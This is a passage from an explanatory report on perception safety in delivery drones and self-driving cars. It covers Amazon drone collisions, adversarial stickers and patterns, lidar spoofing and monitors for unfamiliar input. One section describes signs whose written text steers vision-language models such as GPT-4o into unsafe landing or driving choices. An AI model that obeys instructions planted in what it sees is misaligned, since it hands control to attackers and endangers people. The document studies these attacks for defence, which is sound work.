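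| Huntington Woods, Michigan, 20 November 2026 | Fibre-optic cable | None reported | No |

In Waco, the collision damaged the drone's propellers, but the drone still made a controlled landing. Amazon reported the incident itself and paid to repair the cable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an investigation, while the NTSB classified the event as too minor to investigate.

The drone in Huntington Woods hit a cable, lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. According to the FAA's preliminary notice, quoted in Mint, it also "became entangled in power lines". Richman's *Amazon Drone Delivers Shampoo, Then Crashes Onto a Neighbor’s Garage in Michigan* reports that the notice gives no reason for the cable strike. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026). Amazon says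 it tests the MK30 by stopping one motor in flight and checking that the drone can return, but losing a propeller to a cable may do more damage than stopping a motor.

The customer, Jim Brennan, told a local television station that he saw the drone below the cable and realised it would hit the cable as it rose. An FAA assessment that Richman cites says the MK30 normally climbs straight up after dropping a package. If this drone had also come straight down along the same path, it should have hit the cable on the way in. It may have approached at an angle, or moved sideways to find a clear spot for the package.

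Amazon claims the MK30 can detect obstacles such as clotheslines during the delivery descent. That claim doesn't cover the climb, when a downward-facing camera cannot see an obstacle overhead. A drone can still avoid an overhead cable if it detected the cable on the way down and stored its position, or if it has an upward-facing sensor. All three collisions happened during the climb, which makes the detection of overhead obstacles worth investigating, but nothing published shows what the drones had detected.

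In Richardson, a resident who was filming said the drone seemed to move slowly towards the building, Ryan reports in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*. The damage was minimal. Amazon had begun deliveries in the city only in December, according to FOX Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building*. The drone had delivered to a small open area in front of the apartments and apparently hit a gutter on its way up (DroneLife, 2026). Amazon told the city council in March that the building's size had interfered with the drone's satellite positioning.

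This explanation is plausible. A satellite receiver uses the travel time of each satellite's signal to calculate its distance from that satellite. A large building can block the direct signal, so that only a reflection from another wall reaches the receiver. If the reflection travels 20 metres further, the receiver overestimates that distance by 20 metres, and the calculated position can be wrong by several metres. That could explain how the drone came too close to the wall, but not why its obstacle detection didn't keep it away. Amazon removed larger apartment buildings from its service in Richardson, which narrows the drones' operational design domain without requiring the company to solve either problem.

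Amazon told CNN that its drones had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and that it flew nearly 6,000 a day. If the total was between 200,000 and 1 million, the two collisions in Richardson and Huntington Woods amount to one per 100,000 to 500,000 deliveries. Any unreported collision would raise the rate. Two collisions are also too few for a precise estimate, since that count could plausibly occur if the expected number of collisions were anywhere between about 0.2 and 7. Amazon has published no comparable total for 2025, so we can't tell whether collisions have become rarer per flight.

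FLYING reports that Amazon aims for 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At the same collision rate, that many deliveries would result in 1,000 to 5,000 collisions a year. Amazon would probably improve the drones before then, but new delivery areas will bring new obstacles.

### Choosing a place to land away from people

The MK30 drops its packages from the air, so it lands among houses only when it must make a contingent landing. Amazon writes that the drone then uses cameras and radar to look for people, animals, obstacles and unsuitable ground, and tries another spot nearby if the first isn't clear. Staff monitor the flight, but the drone can choose the spot itself.

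Amazon doesn't describe the calculation, but a typical landing program divides the ground into cells. It excludes those that are too steep or rough and a circle around each person it detects, then chooses the point furthest from any excluded cell. It repeats the search on the way down because people move. If the last 20 metres take 10 seconds, someone walking at 1.4 m/s can cover 14 metres in that time and may enter a spot that was empty at the start.

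In a crowd, a spot that looks empty is more likely to contain a person the detector missed. Suppose people are spread at random with an average of ρ per square metre, and the detector independently misses a share m of them. The probability that an apparently empty area A contains at least one missed person is

1 − exp(−m · ρ · A).

A circle with a radius of 3 metres has an area A of about 28 square metres. If the detector misses 10% of people, the probability that the circle contains at least one undetected person is about 3% in a park with one person per 100 square metres, and about 25% in a crowd with one person per 10 square metres, even though the miss rate is the same. Further checks at lower heights help because shoulders that span 5 pixels from 100 metres span 50 from 10 metres, but they help less if an umbrella hides the same person each time.

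A drone can also protect people by staying away from them, which requires no perception but depends on correct preparation. In 2024, a drone in a holiday light show in Orlando, Florida, hit and seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash that seriously injured* (2026) reports that the NTSB found the show's flight area was 59 feet out of place, closer to the spectators. The pilot had also not updated the drones' virtual boundary. The NTSB traced the accident to these and other preventable errors, so the accident is not evidence about how well drones detect people.

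A person's shadow can cause the detector to put the excluded circle in the wrong place. When the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.7 metres tall casts a shadow 4.7 metres long. From 50 metres up, the shadow is 93 pixels long while the shoulders are 10 pixels wide, and the shadow may look more like a standing person than the person does. If the detector centres its box on the middle of the shadow, the circle is off by more than 2 metres. A 3-metre safety margin then extends only about 0.7 metres beyond the person on the side away from the shadow. In the shadow of a building, a person in dark clothes may barely stand out from the ground.

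Unfamiliar clothing matters more from above because few other cues are visible. A green coat can blend into a lawn, and a wide costume can hide the head and shoulders. Someone lying under a picnic blanket may look like just a blanket. Amazon says it trains its software to identify people and animals, and tests landings with unfamiliar objects, but it has published no error rates for either.

Measuring height helps because a standing person rises above the ground whatever they wear. With two cameras a distance B apart, an error of e pixels in matching their images produces a distance error of about

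d² · e / (f · B).

If the cameras are 20 centimetres apart, f is 1,000 and e is a quarter of a pixel, the error from a height of 50 metres is about 3 metres, too large to distinguish a standing person from the ground. At 20 metres the error falls to 0.5 metres, and a standing adult is easy to distinguish. A person lying down is only about 25 centimetres high, so the drone may have to descend to 10 metres, where the error is about 12 centimetres, to detect them this way. At that height it still needs enough battery power to climb away and look for another spot.

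## Adversarial signs, patches and false sensor signals

An adversarial input is an object, image or signal that someone designs to mislead a perception model. For example, an open umbrella can hide a person from a drone by accident, but someone can also print a pattern on the umbrella to mislead the drone's software. The maker of an adversarial input searches for the model's weaknesses, whereas rare conditions such as snow or people in costumes occur regardless of them.

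### How an attacker searches for errors

A model f turns an input x into an output, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the correct answer y. Training lowers the loss by changing the model. An attacker raises it by changing the input, which means solving

max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ), y).

Here δ is the change to the input and S is the set of changes the attacker allows, such as stickers that cover at most a tenth of a sign. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

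A simplified example shows why deliberately chosen pixel changes do much more harm than random noise. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by one unit, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by √10,000, or 100. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction for each pixel so that changes of the same size shift the total by 10,000. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can use their gradients in a similar way to choose how to change each pixel. A low average error on natural images, even rare ones, is therefore weak evidence about the worst-case error.

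In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker either works only from the model's outputs or designs a pattern on a substitute model, hoping that it transfers to the real one.

A physical pattern also has to work from many viewpoints. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide covers 15 pixels at 50 metres and 76 at 10 metres. A 5-centimetre detail grows from one pixel to five. The angle and light change too, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and the attacker usually can't alter the background. Researchers therefore search for one change that works on average over many viewing conditions t:

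max over δ in S of the average over t of loss(f(t(x + δ)), y).

### Altered signs and patches

In the best-known early experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a neural network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). One sticker design worked in all 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). When they filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 mph, the network classified it as the speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

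These were white-box attacks on a classifier with 17 sign classes. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, but a car has to find the sign first. With partly random crops, the rate of the intended error fell to about 70% on average. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the result applied to detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method worked on a detector.

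Results on commercial cars were much weaker. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models that show recognised signs to the driver. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed the patterns using two substitute models. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on a car park roof.

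Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute model, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success in any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. But 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that success on a research model does not carry over reliably to these cars. The test measured only what the car displayed and did not check whether it braked.

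Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they passed its position, even when it had been visible for one second and then hidden for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once.

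Suppose a car remembers a sign once it has detected it, and has 20 independent chances to do so. If an attack hides a real sign 90% of the time, the chance that the car never detects it is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If another attack produces a false sign 10% of the time, the chance that the car detects the false sign at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But memory cannot explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign detection, and the car that failed had it.

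### Patterns that draw a tracking drone closer

Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. The software draws a box around the person in each frame, and the drone moves forwards if the box shrinks. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed umbrellas with patterns that make the tracker shrink its box. If the pattern halves the box's height, a drone that started 12 metres away flies to 6 metres to restore the box's original size. To bring the drone closer than that, the pattern must shrink the box further as the drone approaches.

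The white-box tests used four known trackers and seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone by hand and walked forwards until the box returned to its original size. Two umbrella designs brought the drone to within half a metre in every run, while four others never did. Xie and colleagues report 100% success rates for bringing the drone within a net gun's range of 9 metres, but some of those runs started closer than that.

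They then flew three commercial drones without knowing their software, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

These flights tested the complete system, because each wrong box changed where the drone flew and what it saw next. They are therefore better evidence of a practical weakness than a success rate on stored images. But six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrella designs fooled the commercial drones. Its pattern resembles a small standing person, which probably helped it work on unfamiliar trackers. Xie and colleagues informed the manufacturers and note that someone stalked by a drone could use the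 same method in self-defence.

### Projected and printed pictures of real objects

An attacker can mislead a detector with a picture of a real object, without searching the model for weaknesses. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of face recognition, describes earlier work in which Nassi and colleagues projected images of pedestrians and road signs onto the surroundings of cars with driver assistance. The camera records the projection much as it would record the object. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which tests projected lane markings and obstacles, notes that such pictures exploit what the model is meant to do. The attacker therefore needs little or no knowledge of the model.

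Ordinary advertisements can have the same effect. *bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that leading detectors mistook people pictured in advertisements for pedestrians. It also describes how someone at a printing house could hide a false object in a bus advertisement without having to be near the car.

*PHANTOM* (2025) used anamorphic images, which are distorted so that they look right from a particular viewpoint, to make camera detectors report vehicles that were not there. The images worked on detectors of different designs. YOLOv5, one of these detectors, relied mainly on the wheels and rear edges in the picture. The image and a real vehicle produced nearly identical values inside the network, with a correlation of about 0.97. The method scored 0.71 on a summary measure of sustained success, 4.7 times the score of an older attack that alters an existing object. This measure covers the detector's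 output, not whether a car would brake.

### The stop-sign T-shirt

In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stood near the road in a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign as Waymo cars approached. CarExpert reports that a car stopped completely and drove on only after he walked away or hid the shirt. In the first video he came out from behind parked cars, according to Carscoops, and some viewers objected that the car had stopped for a pedestrian, not the shirt. He repeated the test from the pavement, and the cars stopped in three of four attempts.

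*Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in the OECD's incident database, states that the system mistook the shirt for a real traffic signal. AI generated that summary, and the videos do not show what the software detected. A car may stop because a person near the kerb could step out, or because it correctly detects the stop sign and treats the person as someone directing traffic. School crossing guards and road workers hold up stop signs that drivers must obey, so a car can't ignore a stop sign just because a person is carrying it. Ignoring a genuine sign could injure a child, which is far worse than a few seconds' delay from an unnecessary stop.

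The car drove on after Carr hid the shirt, which suggests that the picture had some effect. But there was no comparison with a plain shirt. A fair test would have the same person stand in the same place many times, wearing the two shirts in random order. If the cars stopped equally often for both, the stop sign would not be the cause. Even if they stopped more often for the sign, that could be deliberate caution. The shirt also wasn't an adversarial pattern in the mathematical sense, because nobody had searched for a design that would maximise the model's error.

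### False lidar returns

A lidar calculates distance as d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. An echo from 20 metres away takes 133 nanoseconds. If another laser's pulse reaches the sensor after 67 nanoseconds, the lidar can report a point at 10 metres instead. An attacker can use such pulses to add false objects, or flood the receiver so that it misses the real echoes.

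To add a false object at a chosen position, an attacker needs to know in detail how the lidar scans and where it is pointing at each moment. Many newer lidars prevent this by randomly varying the timing of their pulses. Flooding the receiver with false pulses doesn't require that knowledge. To resist flooding, some lidars use pulse fingerprinting, which accepts only echoes with the same spacing as the pulses the lidar sent, but among a great many false pulses, some can have the right spacing by chance.

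In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested whether lidar spoofing attacks work on a moving vehicle. Vehicles in earlier experiments had reached at most 5 km/h. The team attacked from the roadside, targeting the lidar of a vehicle approaching at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Their basic flooding attack hid an object in at least 96% of cases until the vehicle was 20 metres away.

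That is close enough to cause a serious crash. A car that needs 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² takes about 40 metres to stop from 60 km/h. If an obstacle appears only at 20 metres, the car hits it at about 55 km/h. A second version of the attack uses partial knowledge of the scanning pattern and also works on lidars with fingerprinting. It succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away, which would leave just enough room to stop from 60 km/h.

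The high-speed runs tested only part of the driving system. To test the whole system, Sato and colleagues used a vehicle controlled by Autoware, a publicly available driving program, at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed private road. The vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized obstacle and hit a mock car. Together, the two experiments make a collision at road speed plausible but don't demonstrate one. They also don't show how a robotaxi with several lidars, cameras and radars would respond.

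*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors instead of a laser to add objects to lidar data or remove them. Mirrors can do this for the same reason that a wet road can create false points. The false data disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to hazardous driving. The driving tests were run in the CARLA simulator, so they are weaker evidence than Sato and colleagues' road tests.

An attacker can also target the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which many systems calculate by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that false points whose pattern changes over time can shift this estimate even in cities and buildings, where earlier attacks often failed because of the many real features.

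### Written text that a model follows

Some experimental driving and drone systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and written questions as input and replies in text. The model can read a sign in the scene and treat it as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for sign wording and colours that lead the model to a wrong decision chosen by the attacker. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but must be able to query the model and know its task and standing instructions.

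They tested two models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, on single decisions from images that they had not used in the search. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted:

| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car from the air | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
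| Choosing a driving action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong answer without any attack, so the signs raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points in the driving task. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better. Both models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

The wording mattered more than the appearance, but both contributed. In the landing task, plain black and white signs succeeded against GPT-4o in 25.5% of the images used for the search, compared with 72.75% when the colours were also optimised. In one driving example, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forwards could cause a collision, but still recommended doing so because of a sign with an instruction to proceed. The model had detected the obstacle, so the error was more in its decision than in its detection.

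Burbano and colleagues also simulated a drone approaching two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. Without an attack, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on the other roof, it flew there in 92% of runs. This tested a complete control loop, but only in a simulator. They also printed signs for a small robot car, and GPT-4o output a command to drive on in about 88% to 93% of cases, compared with 4% without the signs. They calculated these rates from photographs taken by the robot, so the rates measure the model's commands, not collisions.

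### What tracking, maps and other sensors can prevent

Tracking objects over time helps against brief attacks, because the tracker can retain a sign that stickers hide in one frame, and a false object that appears in a single frame may never become a track. It doesn't help when the attack lasts, and the umbrella patterns mislead the tracker itself. Memory can also make a false object easier to establish, as the calculation for remembered signs shows.

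A vehicle can use a map to detect a stop sign that its camera misses and to question one that appears in an unexpected place. But a sign that isn't on the map may still be real, because it may be temporary or held by a road worker, and the map doesn't show pedestrians. An attack on the vehicle's position estimate can also make the vehicle look up the wrong part of the map.

A second sensor helps when the false object exists for only one of them. Lidar measures the flat road surface under a projected pedestrian, and a camera can still record a car whose lidar points have disappeared. The benefit then depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera and the lidar with a 30% chance each, independently:

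| Rule for braking | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of adding a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an object | 9% | 51% |
| Brake only if both report it | 51% | 9% |

No such rule is best against both attacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, finds that when fusion relies mainly on lidar, hiding an object from the lidar leads to a planning error and a collision. An attacker may also target both sensors together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false camera and lidar signals so that they appear to confirm each other.

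Extra sensors offer little protection against instructions written on a sign. The sign is a physical object, so a lidar measurement of it doesn't contradict the camera. The software has to decide whether it should follow the text.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training includes the attacker's search in the training process. Engineers choose the model's weights θ to minimise the worst loss in the permitted set instead of the ordinary loss:

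min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ), y).

If the inner search has ten steps and each takes about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as long. Accuracy on unaltered images usually falls too. The model is protected mainly against changes in the set S, so one trained to resist small stickers may still mistake a projected picture for a pedestrian.

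Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee that a limited set of changes to an image cannot alter its classification. One method classifies many small windows of the image separately and chooses the class with the most votes. Suppose there are 100 windows and a sticker can touch at most 20 of them. The sticker can move at most 20 votes from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 40. If the winner leads by more than 40 votes, no pattern on that sticker can change the result. The method needs extra computing, and it is less accurate because each small window shows only part of the sign. The guarantee fails if the sticker is larger than the engineers assumed.

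Both methods mainly address wrong labels, and Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence for trackers that follow a single object. They tested the umbrella patterns against PercepGuard and VOGUES, two programs that check whether a tracked object behaves consistently. PercepGuard raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases with the original patterns but in only 2.8% after they adapted the patterns to avoid it. For VOGUES, the alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. VOGUES also raised an alarm for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, so a setting that avoids these false alarms would probably miss the adapted attack as well.

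Checks between sensors need a second measurement that the attacker can't easily influence. Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar's position estimate with dead reckoning from inertial sensors, and report that this detected their attack and reduced the position error. This check requires no extra hardware on most vehicles. But because dead reckoning drifts, a slow enough attack might stay within the expected error. The check doesn't protect against false obstacles.

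Lidar makers can strengthen the fingerprint. Sato and colleagues note that a more complex fingerprint needs more pulses, and doubling the pulses doubles the laser power. Makers must limit that power to protect people's eyes, and using more of it for authentication shortens the lidar's range. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a lidar chip that picks new random parameters for each shot, so an attacker who knows the design still can't predict them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) instead proposes recovering the real scene from the full recorded signal, because false points look statistically like real ones once the lidar has reduced the signal to distances.

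To counter attacks that use written text, Burbano and colleagues propose filters that detect instructions in images, or training that discourages the model from following them. They did not test either defense. A driving model has to obey some text, such as a temporary "Road Closed" sign, so ignoring all writing would create new failures.

### Whether an attack has caused an accident

No road or drone accident appears to have been publicly traced to an adversarial input. Researchers staged the collisions in these studies, and the OECD entry on the T-shirt records no actual harm. Investigations of the Uber, Cruise and Amazon crashes point to design faults, software errors and gaps in procedures, or have not established a cause.

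This is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. An attacker can remove an adversarial sign or switch off a laser before anyone inspects the scene, and companies seldom publish the recordings that would reveal an attack. However, most of the attacks require expertise, and someone who wants to cause a crash has easier options, such as stealing a stop sign, which requires no knowledge of the model and endangers human drivers too.

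## Detecting unfamiliar input during operation

A vehicle that cannot recognise everything may still drive or fly safely if its software detects unfamiliar input in time and responds cautiously. A runtime monitor handles the detection, checking during operation whether the perception output is reliable. Many monitors score how much the current input differs from the training data and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This does not require identifying the cause of the difference, so one monitor could in principle react to fog, a bear and an adversarial patch.

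### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence:

1 − max over k of p(k | x),

where p(k | x) is the softmax score of class k for the input x. The bear that a classifier labels a pedestrian with 94% confidence gets an unfamiliarity score of only 0.06. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that this score measures doubt between the known classes, which is a different quantity from unfamiliarity. They tested 14 classifiers of everyday photographs. When the threshold let 95% of familiar photographs pass, scores based on the classifiers' outputs also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar photographs that showed several known objects often looked doubtful.

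A second method measures distance in feature space. The features f are the values that the network calculates just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data:

min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

The matrix Σ describes how widely the features normally vary. If they vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 10. The score can fail because a network learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a dog ranked as less familiar than a known object only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

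Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. Engineers train it on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x̂, summed over all pixels:

‖x − x̂‖².

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test framework for monitors, warns that an autoencoder may fail to detect unfamiliar input if it generalises so widely that it rebuilds that input well too. The reconstruction error also depends on how detailed the image is. Thick fog leaves a smooth grey image that is easy to rebuild, so its error may be lower than that of a familiar street full of leaves and railings.

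An ensemble is a group of M networks that engineers train separately for the same task. Its disagreement is

H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m),

where p_m contains the class scores of network m and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one network gives 90% to "pedestrian" and another gives 90% to "cyclist", the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both give 50% to each, it is zero, because they agree that the image is ambiguous. However, networks that learned from the same examples can all make the same error about a bear. Li and colleagues also point out that disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, although a bear becomes no more familiar when engineers add more pictures of cars. Five networks also need about five times the computing.

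The fifth method estimates how densely the training data cover the part of feature space around the input. It usually takes the features from a vision foundation model. A Gaussian mixture describes the training features as K bell-shaped clusters N_k, each with a share π_k of the data, and the score is

−log Σ π_k · N_k(f).

A normalising flow uses a network instead of clusters. The network reversibly transforms the features into one standard bell-shaped distribution, so it can fit more complicated shapes. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that density gives the best possible ranking if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the feature space. Real unfamiliar inputs are not spread evenly, and the density also depends on the choice of features. Li and colleagues add that a monitor would need to compare an input's probability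 under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, but density gives only its probability under the familiar one. In one of their tests, a density model that fitted the familiar data worse was better at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can raise a false alarm on a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They call this share FPR95, for "false positive rate", because "positive" here means familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes the measure as particularly relevant to safety because it shows the risk of accepting unfamiliar input. But FPR95 fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, which at 30 frames a second means a false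 alarm every two-thirds of a second, on average, on an ordinary road.

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames with 5% false alarms. A million frames contain 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it catches 95. It also raises 49,995 false alarms on the 999,900 familiar frames. The share of its alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 49,995) = 0.19%,

or about one in 500. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, with the monitor still catching 95% of unfamiliar frames. Even then, the vehicle would have a false alarm about every six minutes.

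A monitor can do better by combining successive frames. In the example, an alarm is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely on an unfamiliar frame as on a familiar one, so each alarm multiplies the odds that the input is unfamiliar by 19. This assumes that the unfamiliar condition lasts through all the frames and that the monitor's errors are independent from frame to frame. The second column of the table shows the result. The third column shows the result under a more realistic assumption, that a false alarm in one frame has an 80% chance of recurring in the next and a correct alarm has a 99% chance.

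| Alarms in a row | Chance that the input is unfamiliar, independent errors | Same, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.29% |
| 4 | 93% | 0.36% |

If errors were independent from frame to frame, four frames (about 0.13 seconds) would turn a nearly worthless alarm into a fairly reliable one. But the errors are correlated, which removes almost all of this gain. An odd shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there a thirtieth of a second later, so the next frame adds little new evidence.

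Waiting longer between the frames reduces the correlation, because the vehicle has moved and the view has changed. But a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres during each second of waiting, so *OOD-RL-Bench* lists detection delay among the results that a test should report. A monitor has time to average its scores in fog, which can last for many minutes, but it has only a few seconds to detect a mattress on the motorway.

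### How monitors compare on driving images

A benchmark presented in April 2026 at a software-testing conference compared nine monitors on simulated and real driving images. Distance-based monitors performed best overall, closely followed by density-based ones. Monitors that used reconstruction error or generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce artificial images, gave less consistent results. The unfamiliar images came from three artificial weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack, so the ranking is not evidence of how well the monitors detect new kinds of object.

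*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on both unfamiliar weather and unfamiliar objects. The monitors used features from four foundation models and modelled them in five ways, including Gaussian mixtures and normalising flows. Every monitor learned only from the training images of Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, and other Cityscapes images served as the familiar test data. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that selected monitors missed when they wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. Random guessing would miss 95%.

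| Monitor | Real objects on the road | Artificially inserted objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow on features from Grounding DINO, a foundation model | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Flow on features from a similar network with ordinary pretraining | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| GradNorm (gradients inside the perception network) | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
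| Entropy of the class scores | 88% | 86% | 90% | 86% |

The ranking depends on the kind of shift. In artificial fog, GradNorm was far better than the flow with ordinary pretraining, but on inserted objects it was far worse and did no better than chance. With flows, the foundation model Grounding DINO missed fewer of the images with real objects than CLIP, another foundation model (16% against 37%), but more of the images with real rain from the ACDC dataset (35% against 22%). A monitor chosen for its results in bad weather may therefore detect unknown objects poorly.

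The poor result for distance to the nearest examples also contrasts with the 2026 benchmark, where distance worked best, possibly because of the features used. Keser and colleagues calculated distance inside a network trained to assign a class to every pixel, where a small object changes few values. Features made a large difference elsewhere in their results, where a flow did much better with Grounding DINO than with ordinary pretraining.

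Grounding DINO's figures are probably optimistic. Keser and colleagues tried many combinations and highlighted those that did best on the test data, whereas a manufacturer must choose before it knows which unfamiliar inputs will occur. Artificially inserted objects can leave traces of editing that a monitor may detect instead of the object. ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in its roads and cameras as well as its weather. The shift must also be fairly strong for reliable detection. The same monitor missed 36% of images in thinner artificial fog but none in thicker fog.

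Errors in the test data add to the uncertainty. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) found flaws affecting up to 13% of the objects in widely used test sets of unfamiliar objects. There is even less evidence about lidar, for which the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) found relatively little research on unfamiliar input and no benchmark dataset made for it.

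### Whether unfamiliar input leads to errors

Keser and colleagues tested whether their monitor could also predict errors. They trained three networks on Cityscapes to assign a class to every pixel, ran them on images of Indian roads, and used the monitor to discard the least familiar images. They scored the networks by the average overlap between the predicted regions and the true ones.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
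|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Accuracy rose at every step for all three networks, so the score contains information about errors. But discarding three-quarters of the images raised accuracy by only 4 to 6 percentage points, and a moving vehicle can't ignore that much of its input.

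Familiar conditions can also cause many errors. A monitor trained on nuScenes should classify night as familiar, yet the camera detectors' scores fell by more than half at night. Conversely, lidar detectors trained only in clear weather scored higher as snowfall in Michigan became heavier. A very unfamiliar object, such as an inflatable dinosaur on the pavement, may need no response beyond leaving some space.

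Even a monitor that perfectly identifies unfamiliar input could miss most perception errors. Suppose 1% of frames are unfamiliar, and the pedestrian detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of unfamiliar frames and 1% of familiar ones. The total error rate is then 1.09%, and unfamiliar frames contribute 0.10 percentage points of it, or about 9% of the errors. The monitor would miss the other 91%, and 90% of its alarms would be for frames in which the detector made no error.

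Making a model work in fog is often better than having it flag fog as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues show that these two aims can conflict. They tested outlier exposure, a method that trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on images from another dataset. It improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on known objects whose appearance had changed.

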